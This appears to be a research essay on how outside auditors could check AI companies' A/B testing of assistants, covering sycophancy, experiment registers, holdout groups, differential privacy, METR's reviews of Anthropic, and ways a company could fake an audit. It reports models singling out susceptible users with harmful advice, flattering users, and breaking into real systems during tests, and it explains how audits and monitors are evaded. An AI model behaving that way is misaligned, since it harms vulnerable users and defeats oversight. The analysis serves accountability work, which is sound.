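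Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, favor black-box audits partly because their results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI would behave in practice". This seems too strong, because the results are faithful to the version that answered the auditor, which may differ from the version other people get. A company could also recognize an auditor's prompts and treat them specially. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such special treatment could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider more than an undisclosed update would.

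Personalization makes comparisons even harder, because if an assistant remembers past chats, two people on the same version can get different answers to the same question. An auditor can avoid this by opening new accounts and switching memory off, but the audit then covers a product that regular users don't have and misses any test the company limits to long-standing users. Giving every audit account the same scripted history would be better, because the auditor could then study memory without letting it vary between accounts.

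### Donated chat logs

Volunteers could donate their chat histories, as others have shared the ads in their Facebook feeds. Donated logs record the app's replies to real users, including the effects of memory. They might also reveal behavior that scripted questions would never trigger, such as the harmful advice that the model trained by Williams and colleagues gave mainly to susceptible users.

Logs are hard to compare, however, because people ask different things. If people who get flattering answers are also more likely to ask for reassurance, researchers can't tell from the logs whether those people are on a different version. Researchers could reduce this problem by also having all the volunteers send the same questions, but they would still have to work out who was on which version. If 1,000 volunteers each asked 77 questions and the researchers could not sort the volunteers by version,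 the 77,000 answers would fall far short of the 1.4 million needed. Answers from one account may also resemble each other, and would then provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers.

Privacy is a bigger problem for chats than for ads. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their colleagues, and those colleagues have not agreed to take part. Researchers could let donors delete anything before sharing, but donors would probably delete the most personal conversations, where flattery may do the most harm. Running the analysis on donors' devices and collecting only the scores would preserve more of the evidence, but would make the results harder for other researchers to check.

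### Protecting people who test in good faith

The account-based methods require many accounts and automated questions, both of which a company's terms of service may forbid. The company can then close the accounts or threaten to sue, even if the research is in the public interest. Facebook, for example, suspended the NYU researchers.

In 2025 Longpre and others proposed legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. To help with this kind of audit, such a "safe harbor" would have to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because researchers who lose their accounts can't finish. It would also need a workable definition of good faith, which might include protecting other people's data, limiting the load on the service and reporting dangerous flaws privately first.

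Companies reasonably worry about unlimited testing. Cen and Alur point out that someone with unlimited queries could, in theory, reconstruct a model, and they suggest that a cap may be appropriate. A cap of 100,000 queries per audit would leave plenty of room to monitor for changes or compare two known versions, but it would rule out both the search for version B through averages and the 59-account search.

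### What no outside test can settle

Outsiders can't prove that there is no hidden arm. Even with a perfect fingerprint, an auditor who checked 300 random accounts and found nothing unusual could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of users were on another version. For an assistant with 10 million users, that could still be almost 100,000 people.

The burden of proof therefore matters. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a choice between two hypotheses, in which the auditor starts by presuming either that the company complies with a rule or that it doesn't. If auditors presume compliance, a small hidden arm will nearly always go unpunished, because outsiders can't gather enough evidence against it. If they presume non-compliance, the company has a reason to hand over evidence. Presuming non-compliance seems more sensible for facts that only the company can easily check,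 but it would be unfair to a company that has no practical way to prove compliance.

Outsiders also can't collect answers from a test that has already ended, unless someone saved them at the time. And they can't easily measure how a version affects its users. To detect the invented test's rise in the return rate from 40.0% to 40.6%, they would need to track about 105,000 people on each version and know which version each person had.

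Outsiders also can't see why the company chose a version. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits can't reveal what developers intend or whether they follow good practices.

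## What access would an auditor need to check an optimization loop?

Only the company has the rejected versions and the reasons for its choice, so an auditor has to know what to request. A decade of ad oversight is a good guide to some of these requests, but assistants differ from ads in ways that change what is worth requesting.

### Where the comparison with advertising holds

Companies tune both ad delivery and assistants on private metrics, so some lessons from auditing ad delivery also apply to assistants. An archive of outputs doesn't show what the system optimizes, and an auditor who only recalculates a company's figures can't tell whether the figures are true.

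The comparison with ads does not hold for the archive. An ad is fixed, and a platform may show it to thousands of people. The advertiser wants it seen, so the platform can publish it without exposing anyone. An assistant writes each reply once, for one person, often in a conversation that person would never want published. A public archive of chats would be terrible for privacy and, like donated chat logs, hard to learn much from.

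A version of the assistant, unlike a single chat, stays fixed and reaches many people, so the nearest equivalent of an ad library is a register of experiments. It would list every test a company runs on its users and hold the experiment record for each. A company that runs 10,000 tests a year would add that many entries, compared with billions of chats. Each entry would include the versions that lost, which an archive of outputs never contains.

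Researchers studied ad delivery on Facebook by buying ads and reading the reports on who received them. Auditors of AI assistants can't do the same, because no customer of an AI company gets a report on who received which version. But they could use the thousands of A/B tests the company has already run, whereas the ad researchers had to build their own controlled comparisons. These tests assign users at random, so they are about the best evidence there is of how a version affects people.

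An audit of the loop has to answer seven questions:

| Question | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|
| What did the company select for? | Definitions of launch metrics and reward signals, with their weights and the dates of any changes |
| What did it try and reject? | A complete register of tests, including abandoned ones |
| Who got each version? | Assignment logs, with scrambled user identifiers |
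| What happened to them? | Results for each version by groups the auditor chooses, and a random sample of conversations |
| Why did the company release the winner? | Documents written before the launch, and interviews |
| Does harm build up? | Archived versions and a holdout group |
| Can the auditor check independently? | Queries to every version, and the power to add a measure or request a test |

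### Metrics, weights and the tests that lost

A list of reward signals is little use to an auditor without the weights. Two of the chatbot versions that Han and colleagues built at Meta used the same signals and differed only in the weight on hearts, yet one drew far more hearts than the other. An auditor who knew only the signals' names would have thought Meta had trained the two alike.

Teams rarely give metrics explicit weights when deciding whether to launch. They look at several numbers and argue, so the auditor needs the plan they wrote before the test. Suppose a team compares two equally good versions on 20 unrelated metrics. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one metric will show a significant difference, and the team may sincerely come to believe that this metric was the one that mattered. The auditor also needs the definition of each metric, since a "quality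 score" could be a prediction of whether the user will return.

The register has to be complete because a company that chooses which tests to hand over will probably choose favorable ones. Records can also go missing by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident.

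Anthropic had strong reasons to get that search right, but it still overlooked part of its own records. An auditor could check for similar gaps in an experiment register by comparing its entries with the company's deployment logs, since any version that served users but has no entry is a test missing from the register.

### Who got each version, and how they fared

Mundane errors can make the totals for each arm badly wrong. Suppose version B in the invented test was no better than A at bringing people back, but a bug deleted the logs of 5,000 B users who never returned. B would appear to have 495,000 users, of whom 200,000 came back, a rate of 40.4% instead of 40.0%. The bug would produce two-thirds of the gap that led the company to release B. An auditor could spot the problem from the sizes of the arms, because an even random split of 995,000 people would be this uneven only about once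 in two million tests.

Other errors are visible only in individual users' logs. If B's users were more likely than A's to be in a second experiment at the same time, that experiment might explain the difference. A similar overlap hampered Anthropic's search for the memory bug in Claude Code.

The auditor also needs to choose how to divide up the results. Version B endorses 12% of false claims on average, up from 10%. That could mean a slight rise for everyone, or a jump to 60% for a vulnerable 2% of users and a rise to only 11% for the rest. The company could accurately report the same average in both cases. The experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to single out susceptible users, suggest that the second case is worth looking for.

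Some harms never appear in the logs. The company can see that someone came back, but not that they stopped speaking to their sister. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals for social media feeds, makes a similar point about benefits, which is that platforms need data other than engagement, such as surveys, to learn what people value over the long term. An auditor could have the company survey a few thousand people in each arm of the test. The company would also have to keep a random sample of conversations from each arm until the audit is over, so that the auditor can grade them for problems nobody thought of during the test.

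### Why the company released it

An auditor can't tell from metrics alone whether a company overlooked a problem or knew about it and went ahead with the release. Which of these happened with GPT-4o is still unclear. The auditor therefore also needs the launch memo, testers' comments and any objections, all dated before the release. An explanation written afterwards is a poor substitute because its author already knows what went wrong.

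Documents may also leave out doubts raised in meetings. Brundage and colleagues note that companies may press safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early to meet a deadline, and someone under such pressure may not put it in writing. Interviews help here, and companies have agreed to them before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts, written answers to questions and interviews with staff.

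### Whether harm builds up

An A/B test normally compares a new version with the current one, so every test can miss a slow drift. In the earlier invented case, choosing versions by return rate raises the rate of false endorsements by 0.35 percentage points per launch. Detecting a rise from 10% to 10.35% would take about 117,000 graded answers from each version. After ten launches the rate would be 13.5%, and detecting the difference between that version and the original would take only about 1,300 graded answers from each.

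For that comparison, the company only has to keep the old model and its settings so that the auditor can query it. But an archived model can't show whether a year of use made people lonelier or less able to decide things for themselves. To measure effects on people, the company has to keep a randomly chosen holdout group on an older version for a long time.

A holdout of 1% of the invented assistant's users would contain 100,000 people. Comparing them with everyone else would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.44 percentage points in a 40% return rate. The same comparison could detect a rise of about a third in a problem that affects 0.07% of users, such as the possible signs of psychosis or mania that OpenAI counted.

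Without a holdout, the company could compare users before and after a launch, but the news, the season and the mix of users change too. It could also study people who chose to stay on the old version, but they are unlikely to resemble the people who switched.

Holdouts have problems of their own:

- **People leave.** If the new version keeps lonely users who would otherwise have quit, its remaining users will look lonelier even if it harmed nobody. The auditor has to follow everyone the company originally assigned, including those who left.
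- **Old versions may be dangerous.** The company should give the holdout group urgent safety fixes, which means the comparison can't measure what those fixes do.
- **The old version may share the fault.** The version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing its flattering update was sycophantic too, so it would have been a poor baseline for measuring the harm from flattery.
- **Ten launches produce one result.** A holdout shows that something changed over the year but not which launch did it. Starting a new group every few months would narrow this down.

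### Letting the auditor run tests

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor with black-box access can ask a system new questions instead of relying on past records, and doesn't have to understand its inner workings. Both advantages become much more valuable when the auditor can query every arm of a test. Comparing A with B takes about 7,600 answers, which would cost $76 at one cent each, a tiny fraction of the cost of searching for B from outside.

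The auditor's queries must go through everything a user's message does, including the system prompt, memory and any step that selects among replies, like Chai's.

To answer some questions, an auditor would need to run a new experiment. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) observes that only social media platforms can fully test alternative feeds, and that political and financial pressures limit the tests they run and share. The study partly avoided this limit by using a browser extension that reorders participants' feeds as they browse. A similar extension could reword an assistant's replies, but it couldn't restore a version of the assistant that the company had rejected.

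The auditor therefore needs the power to make the company add a measure to a running test or run a new test. It would be wrong to put users on a version the auditor expects to hurt them, so the version introduced in a new test should be the one expected to be safer.

### An audit of the invented test

Suppose an auditor picks the test of versions A and B from the register. The entry lists return visits within 28 days as the launch metric and crashes as the only guardrail, so nobody measured false endorsements. The auditor recounts the returning users from the logs and finds 200,000 for A and 203,000 for B. The arms are the same size, and neither has an unusual share of users in other tests, so B did bring more people back.

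The auditor then collects 3,800 messages containing false claims from each arm's stored conversations. If one message in 50 contains such a claim, this means screening about 190,000 messages per arm, which software can do. Graders who don't know which version wrote each reply find the following:

| Topic | Share of false claims | Version A endorses | Version B endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and schoolwork | 60% | 8% | 8% |
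| Health | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| Personal disputes | 20% | 16% | 23% |
| All topics | 100% | 10% | 12% |

B is no worse on schoolwork. The rise on personal disputes is far too large to be luck, even allowing for three comparisons. The rise on health could still be luck, because there are only 760 health messages per arm. The auditor would need about 1,800 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. Users of a flattering assistant may also start to make different claims, so the auditor checks the results by sending the same messages to both archived versions.

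The launch memo mentions only return visits. But a tester wrote in the comments that B "gives in too easily" about arguments with family, and a manager replied that the numbers looked good. The company didn't follow up on a warning it had, which is worse than never having had one.

It is still unclear whether the flattery brought people back. The auditor asks the company to build version C, which is B with extra training to stop it from endorsing false claims, and to compare all three versions for 28 days with 500,000 users each. If 40.6% of C's users return, the flattery wasn't increasing return visits, and the company can release C without losing any. If C's rate falls to 40.0%, the flattery was probably what drew people back, and the company would have to defend it or accept fewer return visits. The extra training could also change other things, such as answer length, so the auditor would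 have to check for that before drawing either conclusion.

Whether B fails the audit depends on the standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies don't generally make structured, standardized claims about risk that someone else can cleanly verify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the same problem applies to flattery. "We do not optimize for flattery" is hard to test, but an auditor could easily check a commitment that no release will raise false endorsements by more than half a percentage point. B would fail that check because the entire 95% confidence interval for the rise, 0.6 to 3.4 points, is above the limit.

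### How this compares with published schemes

When Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient, the debate was mostly about how deeply an auditor should see into a model. For checking an optimization loop, it is more important to see several versions and how one was chosen over the others. Access to documents, part of what they called "outside-the-box" access, comes closer to providing this than access to the model's weights does.

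Brundage and colleagues go further and define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company:

| Level | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, which they recommend as a baseline for all leading AI systems |
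| 2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word |
| 3 and 4 | Not yet feasible, technically or organizationally |

Most of the access needed for the seven questions would fit level 2. Company records, interviews and queries to old versions need no new technology. Proving that a company hasn't hidden a test is much harder and probably belongs at the top of the scale.

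Brundage and colleagues' scheme also suits optimization loops because it covers social harms such as addiction to AI and lets auditors define their own metrics instead of only checking the company's. They also recommend that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. In the invented test, the finding about B might expire as soon as the company changes the reward signals. They say auditors should see training processes and governance records, which would include reward signals and launch memos. To audit tests on users, auditors also need the register, the assignment logs and the holdouts.

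The Knight-Georgetown proposals start instead with what a system ought to optimize. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) defines long-term user value as outcomes that fit people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". The full report, *Better Feeds*, calls for detailed transparency about design and for assessments of long-term impact. Holdouts are the most direct way to assess that impact. Combined with surveys, they could show whether people who got a year of updates were happier with how they had used the product than people who didn't.

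### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest working example of this kind of access. It concerns catastrophic risks and the speed of AI research, not tests on users, but it shows how much an auditor can depend on records that the public doesn't get.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

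The public version ran to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but it gave readers a more flattering selection of material. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, because details of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. The effect on readers is the same either way, and an auditor of user tests who received only examples chosen by the company would be in the same position.

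The public and internal versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but most readers would have taken it to mean a figure well below two.

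Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, with the aim of helping evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work inside Anthropic and that the company can't veto their publications. It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

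Those redactions can be extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the conclusions that depend on redacted evidence, but they can tell which ones those are. Auditors of user tests should insist on the same right, since companies will often want to keep their launch metrics from competitors.

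Access has also let METR disagree with Anthropic. In a review of the company's February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

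### Cost, volume and delay

Audits like these take skilled people. METR's assessment of research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work, or about $160,000 if a skilled auditor costs $300,000 a year. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but it might bankrupt a ten-person startup.

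A threshold could exempt small companies and trivial changes. It should depend on how many people will receive the winning version, not on how many took part in the test, because OpenAI tested its flattering update on a small group before releasing it to everyone. The apparent size of a change is also a poor measure, since one line in a system prompt can affect every answer. A reasonable rule might cover any change that can alter the assistant's replies and will reach more than a million people. A test of button colors would then need only a one-line entry in the register.

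That could still leave thousands of tests, so random sampling helps. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests in a year and 1% of them lead to a harmful release. A random sample of 300 would include three of these on average and has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling is a good way to estimate how common such problems are but a poor way to catch any particular one, because each test has only a 3% chance of being sampled. It therefore makes sense to audit every major model release and anything that draws many complaints, and to sample the rest.

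The auditor should draw the sample from the full register after the records are final. If the company knows in advance which tests the auditor will examine, it can clean up the records of those tests, much as Meta cleaned up the results of Ad Library searches that regulators were likely to run.

Software can do much of the reading. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An auditor could screen conversations from test arms in a similar way. But Claude was checking the conduct of Claude models, so an outside auditor would want to use a different model and have people read a random sample of what the software dismissed.

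Most audits need not slow releases down, though companies also worry that they will. Testing software already stores the versions, assignments and results, so it can fill in most of a register entry, and the auditor can do the rest after the launch. But users may have been harmed by then. For major releases, a short check beforehand seems worth the wait, since grading a few thousand replies takes hours or days. Checking every version would be impossible at a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does. The auditor there would do better to review the reward signals occasionally, monitor the model's behavior automatically, and step in when either changes sharply.

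Audits could also make companies measure less. If a record of rising false endorsements can be used against a company, its safest course is not to measure them, and staff may raise doubts in calls rather than in writing. Auditors can learn about some of those doubts through interviews. The best remedy for the missing measurements is probably to require a few standard ones, including sycophancy, for every major release.

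## Can auditors get this access without exposing users or being deceived?

Some of the records an auditor needs are private to users or valuable to competitors, so companies have good reasons to limit access. But the limits can also help a company hide things, because an auditor who sees only part of the evidence is easier to fool.

### Asking for scores instead of data

In *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose an interface for auditing a platform's ranking system without seeing its code or its data on users. An audit has four steps:

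1. The auditor uploads some content, such as an ad for an engineering job, and lists of men and women who have agreed to take part.
2. The platform calculates each person's relevance score, its prediction of how likely they are to engage with the ad. It holds passing factors constant, such as the time of day.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group fall into each range of scores, adds random noise to the counts and returns them.
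4. The auditor tests whether equally qualified men and women received similar scores.

Unlike the results of buying ads, relevance scores don't depend on rival bidders or on who is online. Platforms also have some of the machinery already, because they let advertisers upload customer lists.

A similar interface could work for an assistant. The auditor could ask how many users in each arm of a test came back within 28 days, or submit a program that grades replies for false endorsements. In either case, the auditor would receive noisy counts. But Imana and colleagues have only a design and a proof, and would need a platform's help to build even the original version.

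### How much does the noise hide?

Even a total can give someone away. If a company reports that 41 users in an arm showed signs of mania, and reports 40 after one person leaves, anyone who knows who left has learned something about that person's health. Differential privacy limits this risk by making every possible result almost as likely without a given person's data as with it:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

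D₁ and D₂ are any two datasets that differ by one person, M is the procedure that produces the noisy result, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives people stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, adding or removing one person can make a result at most 65% more likely, since e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

If each user adds at most one to a count, the platform can meet this standard with noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is 1/ε, so:

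standard deviation of the noise = √2 / ε = 1.41 / 0.5 ≈ 2.8 users

Suppose an auditor compares how many users in two groups received harmful advice. Both counts have noise, so the noise in the difference is larger, about 4 users:

| | First group | Second group | True difference | Noise in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1,200 of 10,000 | 200 | 4 |
| Small groups | 5 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 1 | 4 |

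The rates are 10% and 12% in both rows. The noise is negligible for the large groups, but for the small groups it would put the two counts in the wrong order about 38% of the time.

Removing the noise would not help much in that case, because a difference of one person in 50 could easily be chance. The noise matters more when a small group has a big problem. If the counts were 5 of 50 and 15 of 50, the gap would be 2.5 standard errors without noise, which is statistically significant. With noise it would be only 1.8, and the auditor could miss a threefold difference in harm.

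Small, vulnerable groups therefore lose the most from this kind of protection. An auditor can reduce the problem by requesting counts for everyone in an arm instead of a sample. In an arm of 500,000 users, about 350 might show signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that to 420, noise of 4 users would hardly matter. But if the auditor looked only at teenagers in that group in one country, the counts could fall back to single digits.

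The noise also grows with the number of questions, because they share one privacy budget. An auditor who splits ε = 0.5 evenly over ten questions gets 0.05 for each, and the noise in each count rises to 28 users. Counting messages instead of users requires even more noise, 100 times as much if one person can add 100 messages to a count.

Imana and colleagues calculate that differential privacy multiplies the number of people an audit needs by about four, and by at most 6.34. For example, checking for a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups, across ten ranges of scores and with 95% confidence, takes about 1,300 people per group without the noise it adds and 5,700 with it, by their formulas. The increase is probably overstated for large groups, because the proof allots half of the permitted error to the noise, while noise of 2.8 users in a group of 1,300 is only about 0.2 percentage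 points.

### Secure rooms, remote queries and synthetic data

Noise can protect counts, but it can't protect a launch memo or the definition of a metric. An auditor who needs those has to read the real thing under some kind of supervision. There are three main ways to give auditors access to sensitive records:

| Method | What the auditor gets | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room, physical or virtual | Real records, with limits on what the auditor can take out | Launch memos, single conversations, very small groups | Few people can use it, and outsiders can't easily check the findings |
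| Remote queries | Answers computed from real records | Comparing versions across millions of users | The auditor finds only what they think to ask about, and the company runs the query |
| Synthetic data | Invented records that imitate real ones | Testing software and methods | Rare patterns may be missing, including the harmful ones |

Versions of all three already exist. EU law provides for secure processing environments, METR's staff work inside Anthropic, and Guidehouse used synthetic users to test Meta's method for estimating race. Facebook has also shared data with academics under differential privacy through the Social Science One partnership.

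It makes sense to combine synthetic data, remote access and secure rooms. An auditor of the invented A/B test could develop the grading software on synthetic chats, run it remotely on the real chats from both arms, and then use a secure room to read the launch memo and the conversations of any small group that looked worrying. Synthetic data alone would be a poor basis for an audit, because a company can't build in a pattern that nobody has noticed.

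### When the developer knows where the auditor will look

A company that knows which harms an auditor will measure poorly can exploit the audit without falsifying anything, by spending less on preventing those harms. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a game. The auditor first announces how it will divide its follow-up investigations and its privacy budget among several harms. The company then chooses its safety work to reduce detectable harm at the lowest cost.

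In their example there are three harms, each starting at 1, and the first matters three times as much to society as either of the others. The auditor can treat all three equally, or give the first harm 60% of the investigations and 80% of the privacy budget:

| Harm left after the developer's safety work | Equal attention | Focus on the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| First harm (counts three times) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
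| Second harm | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Third harm | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Weighted total | 4.19 | 3.97 |

Focusing on the first harm reduces total harm by about 5%, but people exposed to the other two end up worse off. Burnat and Davidson report a 17% improvement, using a measure that gives less weight to harm the audit can see. The 5% reduction is more relevant to the people harmed.

The model assumes that the developer knows the auditor's plan, responds to it perfectly and can't tamper with the noise. Burnat and Davidson tested it only in simulations, so whether real developers behave this way is unknown. The closest real-world parallel they give for the privacy budget is the 2020 US Census, which divided a fixed budget among geographic levels and types of statistics, but the census had no developer trying to look good.

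Something similar has happened with scam ads, however. After Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers' identities, fraudulent ads decreased there, but Meta's delivery system showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). According to an internal document, the revenue was "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm would move too. Meta's system moved the ads automatically, whereas the developer in the model chooses where to cut back, but in both cases harm moved to where oversight was weaker.

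### How a company could fake an audit

The most direct way for a platform to deceive an auditor is to give it better answers than ordinary users get. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that auditors currently have to notify platforms in advance, which gives platforms time to prepare.

A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor asks a system to make 400 yes-or-no decisions, 200 for each of two groups, and compares how often each group gets a yes. Changing one decision moves a group's rate by half a percentage point. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, note that if the gap between the groups is one point over the limit, the company could pass by changing two decisions.

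The auditor can plant some cases whose usual outcome they already know, perhaps from an ordinary account. If there are five of these, and the company has a 20% chance of recognizing each one, then:

chance of catching the company = 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵ ≈ 2%

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audited cases in a larger set. The company decides 2,000 cases and locks in the results. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. The company doesn't know which 400 the auditor retrieves, so it has to make nearly any sample of 400 look fair. By their formula, changing 220 of the 2,000 decisions would give the company a 95% chance of passing, and the five planted cases would then catch it 37% of the time.

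That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but fewer might also be enough, and a company willing to risk failing could make far fewer. When Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to data on credit, criminal justice and hate speech, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. That chance remained very low for the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases.

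The auditor also has to keep the planted cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a platform knows what answers the auditor expects, it can always give answers that look both fair and truthful, so a public benchmark can't catch this kind of cheating. Because an assistant's answers vary anyway, the auditor would also have to compare many answers from the audit with many from ordinary accounts.

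A company that leaves out unsuccessful tests is harder to catch because everything it hands over can be true. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on each of four datasets about loans, income and crime. They looked for a model that reversed the decision about a particular person while scoring within 1% of the model an impartial analyst would have picked. They found one for 38% of criminal defendants and 48.5% of credit applicants at a German bank, but only 5% of people in the income data. Requiring models to do well on several metrics reduced the first two figures to 23% and 35%.

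An auditor with the chosen model's complete code and training data would find nothing wrong, because the company did train the model that way and the evidence is in the models it discarded. Selecting among models can also change averages. By choosing among similarly accurate models, Chou and colleagues could move an estimate of how much climate change contributes to extreme wildfire growth from 32% to anywhere between −11% and 48%.

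These were small models that make predictions from tables of data, so the percentages don't apply to assistants. But a company could do the same thing by running 50 A/B tests and disclosing only the one that makes its release look best. Chou and colleagues find that only a plan filed before the search would expose this, and none of the 54 laws, guidelines and standards they reviewed requires one. They doubt that such plans suit products that change constantly, and recommend keeping dated versions of the model instead. That seems right for a product as a whole, but a well-run A/B test already has its main metric chosen in advance, so the company could file that plan on the day the test starts.

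A company can also time its reports or choose samples that favor it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a metric 12 times while an auditor checks some of the reports. If the company knows which reports will be checked, it can give the true figure in those and add five percentage points in the rest without being caught. The auditor can remove this option by choosing the reports at random and keeping the schedule secret.

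A company can also avoid detection by reporting results from a small sample. If it reports a rate of 40% based on 1,000 users, an auditor using the benchmark's rule with no extra tolerance would flag any error above 3.0 points. With 100 users, the threshold rises to 9.6 points, so a five-point exaggeration would pass. Requiring a minimum sample size prevents this, but the requirement is harder to apply to groups that really are small.

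### What would make cheating harder?

No single countermeasure deals with all of these tricks, and several have barely left the page:

| Countermeasure | What it is good for | Where it has been used |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped commitments to logs | Exposing later edits | For audits of AI, mostly in papers |
| Matching records to outside tests | Finding missing data or special treatment of auditors | On data that Facebook gave to academics |
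| Unannounced sampling | Preventing good behavior only on audit days | In the benchmark's simulations |
| Cryptographic proof of which model ran | Exposing a substituted model | For audits of AI, mostly in papers |
| Whistleblowers | Revealing intent and hidden practices | At Meta and OpenAI |
| Penalties | Making cheating expensive | Against Meta in Taiwan and X in the EU |

A company can commit to the contents of its experiment log with very little effort. Each day it runs the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint to a regulator. The regulator can't read the log from the fingerprint, but if the company later alters even one character, the log will no longer match it. This doesn't prove that the log was accurate to begin with, and it can't reveal a test that the company never logged.

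Auditors can fill part of that gap by matching records to outside tests. An auditor could ask a few hundred randomly chosen users for copies of their chats and look for those chats in the company's logs. If the company had left out 1% or more of its users, this would probably reveal the omission. Imana and colleagues cite a case in which correlating data exposed errors in what Facebook had supplied to Social Science One. The errors were apparently accidental, but they undermined research based on the data. Auditors can't use matching to check launch metrics or the reasons for a decision.

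Unannounced sampling catches cheating only if the auditor samples a period when the company cheated. If an auditor secretly picks four months of the year at random, a company that falsifies its reports in three months has a 25% chance of escaping detection. Sampling also requires the company to keep every month's records ready for inspection and the law to allow audits without notice.

A more ambitious option is a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the model or the data. Godinot and colleagues note that these methods usually need the company's active cooperation and may take a lot of computing power. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer. The proof must also show that the model ran on the auditor's query. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.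 But How Much?* (2026) studies a developer that runs the correct model on a different input and presents the result as the answer to that query. Even a perfect proof can't show whether the company rejected a safer version.

Burnat and Davidson describe a related cryptographic system for monitoring the fairness of hiring algorithms, which its developers validated in an industrial deployment. It solves the privacy problem by letting several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. But it assumes that everyone follows the protocol, so it does not prevent deception.

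Whistleblowers and leaked documents can reveal what a company was trying to do. For example, Meta's staff wrote in internal documents about the Ad Library cleanup that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". But leaks come late and unpredictably. The public learned of the 2024 cleanup in Japan only in December 2025. Employees also take a risk by speaking up, and can only reveal what they know.

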